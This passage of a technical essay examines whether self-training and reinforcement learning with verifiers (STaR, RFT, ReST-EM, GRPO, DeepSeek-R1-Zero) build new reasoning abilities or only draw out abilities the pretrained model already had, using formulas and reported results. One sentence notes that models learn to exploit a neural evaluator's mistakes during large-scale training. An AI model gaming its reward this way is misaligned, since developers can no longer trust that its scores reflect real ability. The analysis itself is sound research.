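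The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing, although nearly 89 of its 100 samples per problem were correct. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because the model had largely memorised the human solutions and kept reproducing them. In a separate test, they skipped the fourth step and trained on all the duplicates, which took more compute and gave similar accuracy. Training on different routes to the answer helps, but adding copies of a solution the model can already write often seems to make little difference.

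To get more variety, Yuan and colleagues pooled samples from four models, the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA and LLaMA 2. The pool contained 12.84 distinct solutions per problem, and training on it took LLaMA-7B to 49.3%. Because other models wrote much of the material, this is partly distillation (training a model on solutions from a different and usually stronger one) rather than pure self-training. The other models' solutions added 7.6 points to LLaMA-7B's score, more than its own had. Solutions from smaller models also helped a larger one. LLaMA-33B reached 57.9% with a pool that included its own solutions and those of all four smaller models.

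For LLaMA-7B, RFT took about 10 GPU hours of sampling and 9 of training on the largest pool, compared with 82,000 for pretraining. Models with better pretraining gained less from RFT, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that improving pretraining matters most. Their results support that as practical advice for GSM8K, but a small gain from adding model-generated solutions to human ones is poor evidence about the limits of self-training without human solutions.

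### How ReST-EM works

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) removed the initial fine-tuning on human solutions and repeated the loop for several rounds. They derived their method, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical technique that alternates between two steps.

For a question x, let p(y|x) be the probability that the model writes solution y, and let r(x,y) be 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. The model's chance of success is

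P = Σ p(y|x) r(x,y)

summed over all possible solutions. There are far too many solutions to add up, so EM introduces a second probability distribution over solutions, q, and works with a lower bound:

log P ≥ Σ q(y|x) log r(x,y) − KL(q‖p)

KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p). It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart.

The E-step keeps the model fixed and finds the q that makes the bound as high as possible. If q gives any weight to a wrong solution, the bound contains log 0 and falls to minus infinity, so q can include only correct solutions. Among the distributions that do this, the one closest to p keeps the model's own probabilities for the correct solutions and rescales them to add up to one:

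q(y|x) = r(x,y) p(y|x) / P, or q ∝ r·p

With this choice, the bound equals log P exactly.

The M-step keeps q fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to maximise Σ q(y|x) log p(y|x), which is ordinary fine-tuning on solutions drawn from q. Because the bound started equal to log P and the M-step can only raise it, the model's chance of success cannot fall.

Suppose a model writes correct solution A with probability 0.20, correct solution B with probability 0.05 and wrong solutions the rest of the time. Then A has probability 0.8 under q and B has probability 0.2. A is still four times as likely as B, and no new solution has appeared. If the M-step matched q perfectly on this question, premise 3 would describe the result exactly.

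The M-step trains one network on thousands of questions, and the effects of this training carry over to other questions. The E-step can only reweight existing samples, so anything new has to come from this generalisation and from sampling again with the changed model.

The procedure used in practice also differs from the formula. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, sampling each token from the 40 most likely. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they fine-tuned the original model in each round. Continuing from the previous round's model gave similar scores on the training task but transferred less well to other problems.

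### What ReST-EM achieved

Singh and colleagues tested PaLM 2, a family of Google models, on two collections of problems. MATH supplied 7,500 competition problems for training, and the introductory part of APPS, a programming collection, supplied 2,342. They report these improvements in test accuracy:

| Test | Smaller model | PaLM 2-L (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5.94 points (PaLM 2-S) | 6.34 points |
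| APPS | 5.6 points (PaLM 2-S*) | 6.4 points |

The larger model gained at least as much as the smaller one, whereas in RFT larger models gained less. One possible reason is that the larger model had not first memorised human solutions to the same problems. The tests were also harder than GSM8K, which left more room to improve.

On MATH, accuracy improved little after the first round, with PaLM 2-L scoring 41.0% after the second and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, accuracy fell in the second round. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both datasets, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because its training set is smaller.

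Singh and colleagues also tested whether later rounds added anything beyond more sampling from the base model. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3% on MATH, 1.6 points below the score after three rounds. We would expect this if training brings new solutions within reach, but the gap is small and they did not repeat the runs. In another of their experiments, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which they took as a sign of random variation.

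Fine-tuning a model on its own solutions beat fine-tuning it on human-written ones when both sets covered the same 5,000 or so MATH questions, with one solution for each. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model's solutions are closer to what it would naturally write. The result favours elicitation, because a method that mainly taught new mathematics should work at least as well with expert solutions. The human solutions may also have skipped steps the model needed to write out.

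PaLM 2-S improved even more when trained on solutions from PaLM 2-L, which could solve more of the training questions, than when trained on its own. Self-training is limited partly because the model's own samples include no correct solutions to the hardest questions.

The gains also carried over to other tests. Training on MATH improved GSM8K scores, and training on APPS improved scores on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used for Codex. Of the models compared on the 2023 Hungarian high-school final exam in mathematics, only GPT-4 scored higher than the MATH-trained PaLM 2-L. Neither MATH nor APPS training caused a major loss on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of 23 difficult tasks. This transfer does not favour either side, because training could have unlocked a general ability or taught a new skill that carried over.

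### The rise in pass@k

Singh and colleagues compared PaLM 2-L before and after training, varying the number of solutions sampled per problem at evaluation. The trained model had a higher pass@k at every k they tested, and the gap was usually largest at k = 1. With majority voting over 64 samples on MATH, the trained model scored 48.82% and the base model 44.02%.

Unlike the longer fine-tuning on human solutions by Cobbe and colleagues, ReST-EM therefore improved success on the first attempt without reducing success over many attempts. But a higher pass@k does not require any new ability. If training raises the success rate from 1% to 5% on a problem the base model can already sometimes solve, the chance of solving it within 64 samples rises from 47% to 96%.

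The results by difficulty fit this explanation. ReST-EM helped at every level, including on questions the base model answered correctly less than 25% of the time. It helped most on questions with base success rates between 25% and 75%, which the model could already solve, but not reliably. Singh and colleagues also caution that the trained model's first attempt may still fall short of pass@k when k is large.

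### What came from outside the model

| Procedure | Human-written reasoning | Use of the answer key or tests | Solutions from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR without hints | Examples in the prompt | Filtering | None |
| STaR with hints | Examples in the prompt | Filtering, and hints on failed questions | None |
| RFT | Solutions to all 7,473 training problems | Filtering | None in the basic version, most of the pool in the combined one |
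| ReST-EM | Examples in the prompt | Filtering | None |

Premise 1 holds for ReST-EM and for STaR without hints, apart from the small amount of human reasoning in their prompts. Both substantially outperformed the original model, so self-training can work without hints or a large set of human solutions. The best RFT scores and STaR's rapid early progress on addition with hints are weaker evidence for the elicitation argument because they involved more outside help.

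People also chose the problems in every case, which affected what the model could learn even though it added no solutions. GPT-J, for example, could move up to longer sums only because the training set included short ones.

The groups disagreed about how to find solutions to harder problems. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and that training on them made the model worse. Singh and colleagues objected to rationalization for the same reason and chose higher-temperature sampling instead. The groups used different models and tasks, so each may be right about its own case.

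### How far the model explores

Filtering might limit self-training because the model learns only from its successes. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns from failures. After each batch of attempts, PPO makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one.

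The main comparison used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and GSM8K. Both methods began by sampling from a model fine-tuned on human solutions.

| Training | One attempt | At least one success in 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, two passes | 36% | 76% |
| Human solutions, four passes | 41% | 72% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 80% |
| PPO, starting after two passes | 43% | 80% |
| PPO, starting after four passes | 44% | 77% |

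Expert iteration's 96-attempt score was 8 points higher than that of the model it sampled from, which had made four passes over the human solutions. Half of that gain only makes up for what the model had lost in the extra passes, since the model with two passes already scored 76%. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that neither method found solutions much beyond those available after light fine-tuning. They also note that PPO peaked after only about 30,000 to 60,000 attempts and that partial credit for intermediate steps did not help. They think the models mostly used what they had learned in pretraining.

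The remaining 4 points are still about 53 of the 1,319 test problems. The light fine-tuning also used human solutions, so the comparison does not measure how much self-training can improve a model that has only been pretrained.

Havrilla and colleagues ran that test too, starting with two worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning on human solutions. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 27% of problems at least once in 96 attempts before training, and 83% after either expert iteration or PPO. Taken at face value, these results mean that training greatly expanded what the model could do.

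The prompt probably explains much of it. Yuan and colleagues list LLaMA 2 13B at 28.7% with eight examples in the prompt and one answer per problem. The model with two examples needed 96 attempts to reach a similar 27%, so that score is weak evidence of what the model learned in pretraining. The comparison is not exact, because Havrilla and colleagues describe their models as instruction-tuned, meaning they had already been trained somewhat to follow requests.

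Their settings also discouraged exploration. They penalised PPO for moving away from its starting model, and they sampled at a temperature of only 0.2 when the model had not been fine-tuned on human solutions. Both choices kept training from collapsing but made unfamiliar solutions less likely. The limited exploration they observed may therefore be due as much to these settings as to the pretrained model.

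## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reinforcement learning from a base model

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave its models more room to explore than Havrilla and colleagues had, and trained them for much longer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two resulting models. DeepSeek released the paper as a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, the version for general use, also trained on selected example answers, so R1-Zero is the cleaner test of the elicitation argument.

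### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. To make R1-Zero from it, DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers and put no worked examples in the prompt. The prompt only described a conversation in which an assistant thinks through a question before answering, and specified separate pairs of tags for the reasoning and the answer. R1-Zero's training therefore used less human-written reasoning after pretraining than STaR or ReST-EM.

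The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists the reasoning problems: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 8,000 bugs to fix. Each attempt received an accuracy reward if the verifier accepted it and a format reward if it used the tags correctly. The two rewards had equal weight, and neither depended on whether the reasoning was sound. Guo and colleagues avoided using neural networks to evaluate attempts because they had found that models learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes during large-scale training.

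Each update used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, sampled at temperature 1. The model generated a new batch of attempts every 16 updates. Training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 650 batches and 5.3 million attempts, whereas ReST-EM ran for at most a few rounds. DeepSeek also applied a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Because DeepSeek replaced that copy with the current model every 400 updates, the penalty slowed R1-Zero's drift but did not keep it close to the base model.

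### Group relative policy optimization

PPO usually trains a second network to predict how well an unfinished solution will turn out, and scores each attempt against that prediction. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If the G attempts at a problem earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

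Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. As in PPO, attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

In the cookie problem, two of the eight attempts were right. Counting only the accuracy reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The same calculation for other success counts gives:

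| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success therefore gets more weight than a common one. If all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, as with filtering.

The update then changes the parameters to maximise, averaged over the attempts,

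min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL

Here ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and clip keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once the ratio for a correct attempt passes 1 + ε, raising it further does not increase the objective, which limits how far one batch can move the model. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference copy.

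*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes filtered fine-tuning as a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Filtered fine-tuning would ignore the six wrong attempts at the cookie problem, while GRPO makes them less likely. Some of the probability GRPO takes from them can go to solutions that were not in the batch.

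But GRPO penalises a wrong attempt as a whole. Attempt 7 correctly found that Beth had 96 cookies and only forgot to divide by 16, yet it gets the same −0.58 as attempt 2, which divided eight dozens by 16 as if they were eight cookies. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) shows that wrong solutions can contain a lot of useful material. After fine-tuning on 19,000 solutions written by R1, all with wrong final answers, Qwen2.5-14B did far better on a hard mathematics contest than its instruction-tuned version, and scored only 5% to 10% below a model trained on 19,000 correct solutions.

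### What the wrong solutions contribute

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much wrong solutions matter in training. They trained two models on mathematics problems, sampling four solutions per problem from the current version of the model. RAFT repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning with these new samples, and RAFT++ adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping. Both methods learn only from correct solutions. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

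| Method | Wrong solutions used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | None | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | All | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Only where another attempt succeeded | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Only where another attempt succeeded | 56.4% | 28.5% |

GRPO beat RAFT++, which trains only on correct solutions, by just 0.2 points on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Correct solutions alone therefore gave nearly all of the gain. Reinforce, which also learns from every wrong solution, did worse than RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's lead over Reinforce to problems on which every attempt failed, because GRPO skips those problems while Reinforce penalises the attempts.

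RAFT improved faster at first, but the model's entropy fell quickly. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and a model with low entropy keeps writing similar solutions. GRPO eventually overtook RAFT, which suggests that wrong solutions help mainly by keeping the samples varied.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B only on wrong solutions. The trained models had higher pass@k than their starting versions at every k up to 256, and often matched or beat models trained with PPO and GRPO. Training only on correct solutions raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger k. The choice of wrong solutions may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses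 than from random wrong answers.

The wrong-only result favours elicitation. Those models never trained on a correct solution, so training could only steer them away from errors, and their remaining behaviour was good enough to raise their scores. Penalties can also build a skill when there are few options. In the 30-move game, a player who learned to avoid the nine wrong options at each move would end up playing the right one. But a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so ruling out a few errors won't lead it to the right one unless pretraining has already narrowed the choices.

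### What changed during training

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels of MATH rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there.

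Memorised test answers probably do not explain the improvement. DeepSeek removed pretraining texts that shared a ten-token sequence with a test question or its solution, but acknowledges in the supplement that reworded copies could have remained. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, which was held after the July 2024 cutoff for V3-Base's training data.

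The responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues observed more checking of earlier steps and more switching between approaches, although no reward was given for either. In an example that became known as the "aha moment", an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the start.

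To measure the change, Guo and colleagues counted reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was rare at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after update 8,000. Longer responses contain more words, however, so the count could have risen even if reflective words made up no larger share of the text. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200, and Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in length and accuracy to that change. The higher limit may also explain part of the late rise in "wait".

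### What a few thousand examples could transfer

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct solutions to several thousand prompts, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the results. It then ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 further examples, and ran reinforcement learning again. The final R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only 1.9 points above R1-Zero.

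The first stage is more informative for our question. After fine-tuning on the few thousand rewritten examples, and before any reinforcement learning of its own, the model scored 59.0% on AIME. R1-Zero had gained 62 points over 10,400 updates, and fine-tuning on these examples reproduced about 43 of them. If R1-Zero had learned many separate mathematical skills, we would not expect so few examples to transfer most of the gain. The result suggests that V3-Base already had much of the necessary mathematics and mainly lacked a way of working through long problems. However, the examples were long and carefully selected, and fine-tuning on them did not reproduce the other 19 points.

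DeepSeek also compared two ways of training a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one version with more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, and the other by distillation from the 800,000 examples used for R1.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
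| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation did better on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME, so the smaller model was capable of much better reasoning than it reached through its own attempts. Good solutions may have been too rare in its samples, as with the locked models on MATH, or it may have learned something new from R1's solutions. Either way, the comparison is about the limits of self-training in the 32-billion-parameter model. It doesn't explain where R1-Zero's ability came from, because R1-Zero had no teacher.

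DeepSeek had less success with two smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from a base model works only if that model is capable enough. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for its developer's instruction-tuned version.

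### Reflection and accuracy before training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked how much self-reflection was present before reinforcement learning. They ran V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's prompt and searched the answers for self-reflection using keywords and a language model judge. V3-Base already produced a fair amount of it, including "Aha!" and "wait". In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

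The "aha moment" is therefore not evidence of a new behaviour. Training made reflection more common, as the third premise of the elicitation argument would predict. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate, so counting reflective words is a poor way to measure reasoning. Neither word count measures whether training made R1-Zero better at finding its own mistakes.

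The prompt also affects how large a gain appears. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models with different prompts and averaged their scores over five mathematics tests:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 prompt | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen's own chat format | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

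They suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text, which would explain why the model does best when given only the question. With suitable training problems, reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to about 40% with any of the three prompts that contained no examples. With DeepSeek's prompt, that is a gain of about 32 points, but 25 of them only restore what the model could do before this training when given the question alone.

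The same problem affects the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, who used Qwen's chat format. Before training, their Qwen model scored 23.6%, but the same model averaged 41.7% on the same three tests when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question. The two groups used different sampling settings, so these scores are only roughly comparable. Even so, a better prompt and a lower temperature might account for about half of the 33-point gain that Xiong and colleagues attribute to GRPO.

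It is less clear that R1-Zero's starting AIME score of 15.6% was misleadingly low. Unlike the Qwen models, V3-Base rarely answered questions without a prompt format, and DeepSeek's prompt made it more likely to answer. A different prompt might have raised the score, but Guo and colleagues do not report how V3-Base scored with worked examples. A better prompt would have to add about 62 points to account for the final score of 77.9%.

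Liu and colleagues found two more signs of elicitation in the Qwen models. With Qwen's chat format, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on easy GSM8K problems nearly doubled its score on much harder tests and gave a better final result than the other problem sets they tried. They conclude that the training reinforced good reasoning habits and did not add knowledge. They also brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 216 GPU hours. A large gain after so little training is good evidence of elicitation in that model. The same argument does not apply to R1-Zero, which took about 101,000 GPU hours on a different type of chip.

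### Why the responses grew longer

Guo and colleagues treat R1-Zero's longer responses as a sign that it learned to spend more time on problems. Liu and colleagues argue that the usual form of GRPO lengthens wrong answers for an unrelated reason. GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong attempts of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, each token of the short one gets a penalty of 0.0058, ten times the penalty on each token of the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and among correct answers it favours short ones.

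Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. They compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. Some of the growth under GRPO therefore accompanied real improvement, and some came from GRPO's formula.

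Other experiments connect the extra length to wrong solutions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that, with one fine-tuning method, training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that removing the length bias did not change how training on correct solutions compared in accuracy with training on wrong ones.

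We do not know how much this bias affected R1-Zero. The formula printed in *Nature* does not divide by response length, but it does divide by the standard deviation. The code may differ from the printed formula, since Liu and colleagues found an unintended division by length in all five public PPO implementations they checked. At most, the bias explains the length of R1-Zero's responses, not why many more of its answers were right.

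### Model-written text in the pretraining data

If V3-Base had learned from another model's reasoning during pretraining, some of R1-Zero's ability would have come from a stronger reasoner. The supplement states that the pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added model-written text. It also says that some web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI models, which V3-Base could have learned from indirectly. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models.

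Outsiders cannot check this, because DeepSeek has not released the training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* criticises the DeepSeek paper for not disclosing it. Lewis Tunstall, one of the paper's referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggest DeepSeek's method could work without OpenAI's examples.

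V3-Base could not have learned from the answers of o1, the first of the new reasoning models, because OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, two months after the stated cutoff for V3-Base's data. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B addresses the same concern, since that model came out in August 2024 and still improved substantially. Both models could still have learned from ordinary step-by-step answers by earlier, weaker chat models.

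DeepSeek's explanation gives pretraining a large role. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base's mathematics and programming training texts contained a great deal of written reasoning, which allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve. They also write of "unlocking" the potential of pretrained models, but elsewhere in the paper they describe new reasoning capabilities emerging.

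## What reweighting a model's own samples can and cannot do

DeepSeek's explanation of R1-Zero is close to premise 3 of the elicitation argument, that training a model on a selection of its own solutions only makes it do more often what it already did. The formulas for filtering and for reinforcement learning both support this premise for one problem considered alone, but not for a network that trains on thousands of problems at once.

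### One problem on its own

Filtering a model's solutions gives a distribution proportional to r·p, the reward times the model's own probability, as in the E-step of ReST-EM. Reinforcement learning usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. It then maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward of solutions from the trained model π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible π, define

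π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, or π* ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β)

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

Take the earlier example, in which a model writes correct solution A with probability 0.20, correct solution B with probability 0.05 and wrong solutions otherwise:

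| | Before training | β = 0.5 | β close to 0, or filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Solution B | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Wrong solutions | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0 |

A stays four times as likely as B throughout, and a correct solution that started with probability zero would stay at zero. This remains true if the developers replace the reference with the trained model and optimise again, much as DeepSeek did every 400 updates. Each round multiplies the weights by exp(r/β) again, so after n rounds the distribution is proportional to π_ref·exp(nr/β). That is closer to pure filtering, but the correct solutions keep the same proportions relative to one another.

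Ideal reweighting also cannot reduce pass@k. A revised version of *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves this: the reward multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, which is never below one. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts, the cause must be something the formula leaves out. One possible cause is the finite batch size. A batch of 16 attempts at the problem above would include A 97% of the time but miss B 44% of the time, and an update on a batch that contains A but not B can make A more likely and B less likely.

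### Problems the model never solves

The formulas assume that training can reweight every possible solution, but in practice it only has the ones that turn up in the samples. With k independent samples, a solution of probability p appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For 32 samples, the number that ReST-EM drew per mathematics problem, this gives:

| Probability of the solution | Chance of finding it in 32 samples |
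|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 48% |
| 0.001 | 3% |

If all 32 attempts at a problem fail, it provides no learning signal under filtering or GRPO, whether the model's true success rate on it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10³⁰. Drawing more samples helps slowly. Wu and colleagues calculate that even 8,192 consecutive failures rule out only success rates above about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

A large training set makes this less severe. If a model has a success rate of 0.001 on each of a thousand different problems and draws 32 samples per problem, it should solve about 30 of them in the first round. It can learn from those 30 even though it would probably have failed on any particular problem.

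*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, can make a correct response reliable in a number of steps that grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability that the base model gives that response. But when only the finished answer earns a reward, reducing the error rate below the level reached in pretraining can take a number of verifier checks that grows exponentially with the length of the response. With a reward for each correct step, the number grows only in proportion to the length. The 30-move game had the same contrast between rewarding each move and rewarding only the complete sequence. The paper's results describe the worst case under simplifying assumptions, so they don't show how close a particular language model is to the limit.

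### Why the limit does not carry over to a whole network

If a model stored its probabilities in a separate table for each problem, premise 3 would be true, since training on one problem could not affect another. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose one small training step of size η raises the probability of solution a to problem A. The log-probability of solution b to a different problem B then changes by approximately

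η ∇log p(a) · ∇log p(b)

Here ∇log p is the gradient, a list of how the log-probability of a solution changes with each parameter. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With separate tables, the two solutions have no parameters in common, so the result is zero. In a network, the result is usually positive or negative. It is positive if small parameter changes that make one solution more likely also make the other more likely, and negative if they make the other less likely. The probability of b can therefore change even if the model never sampled b.

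For example, the model might face both the earlier five-step problem, where it gets each step right 30% of the time, and an easier problem that needs only two steps of the same kind.

| | Success rate before | Found in 32 samples | Success rate after | Found in 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem (two steps) | 9% | 95% | 49% | Almost always |
| Hard problem (five steps) | 0.24% | 7.5% | 17% | 99.7% |

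In the first round, the model will probably solve only the easy problem. If training on that solution raises the step's success rate to 70%, the model can solve the hard problem in the next round. The single-problem formula would predict no change for the hard problem, because the first round produced no correct solutions to it that training could reweight.

STaR's addition experiment worked this way, since the model succeeded on short sums before longer ones. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, cite a more extreme case, where RLVR on one example produced most of the gain that usually comes from thousands. Training on one example can therefore affect a model's answers to many other problems. But such a large gain from so little material also suggests that the model already had most of the ability, as with the password-locked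 models that recovered after one demonstration.

Shared parameters therefore remove the mathematical guarantee behind premise 3, but that does not mean training builds new abilities. The effect on unsolved problems may be harmful or too small to matter. Experiments are needed to measure how far it reaches.

### The support-preservation argument

Wu and colleagues try to extend the single-problem limit to RLVR in general. They define a model's support as the set of correct solutions it gives a probability above zero. According to their theorem, RLVR cannot add solutions to a model's support, because the model learns only from its own samples and cannot sample a solution of probability zero. It follows that as k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's.

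Softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem therefore uses "already there" in its weakest sense, which is any probability above zero. With unlimited samples, the base model would eventually solve every problem whose solution fits in its input window. Its pass@k would approach 100%, so the ceiling set by the theorem would not exclude any of these problems.

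To make the claim practical, they replace zero with a small threshold, such as a probability of 1 in 10,000, below which a solution is unlikely to appear during training. They then model one update as a mixture of reward-based reweighting and deliberate exploration. For a solution in the low-probability tail, they derive the limit

new probability ≤ γ + (1 − γ) eᵇ (τ + √(2δ))

where γ is the share of exploration in the mixture, b is the strength of the reward (1/β in the notation above), τ is the cutoff for the tail, and δ is the largest allowed KL divergence between the model before the update and the base model. With no exploration, a weak reward and very little movement from the base model, the right-hand side is small and the solution stays rare.

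But the limit stops being informative after a modest amount of training. Raising the success rate on a problem from 10% to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.51. The term √(2δ) alone is then above 1, so the limit rules nothing out, since no probability can exceed 1. The theorem is therefore informative only for models that remain very close to the base model on the problem in question. Wu and colleagues argue that RLVR usually includes a strong penalty for moving away from the base model, but they also discuss methods that drop the penalty, and R1-Zero's penalty used a reference that moved along with the model.

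The revised version of their paper makes a weaker claim. It shows that reweighting can lift a rare correct solution above the threshold and so expand what the model can do in practice. It also contradicts the original version's theorem that RLVR always makes a model's outputs less varied. If a model produces a wrong response with probability 0.9 and the correct one with probability 0.1, training that moves both to 0.5 makes its outputs more varied. The paper also measures which problems base and trained models solve within thousands of samples, and those results do not depend on the theorems.

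### A verifier's choice and the model's own preference

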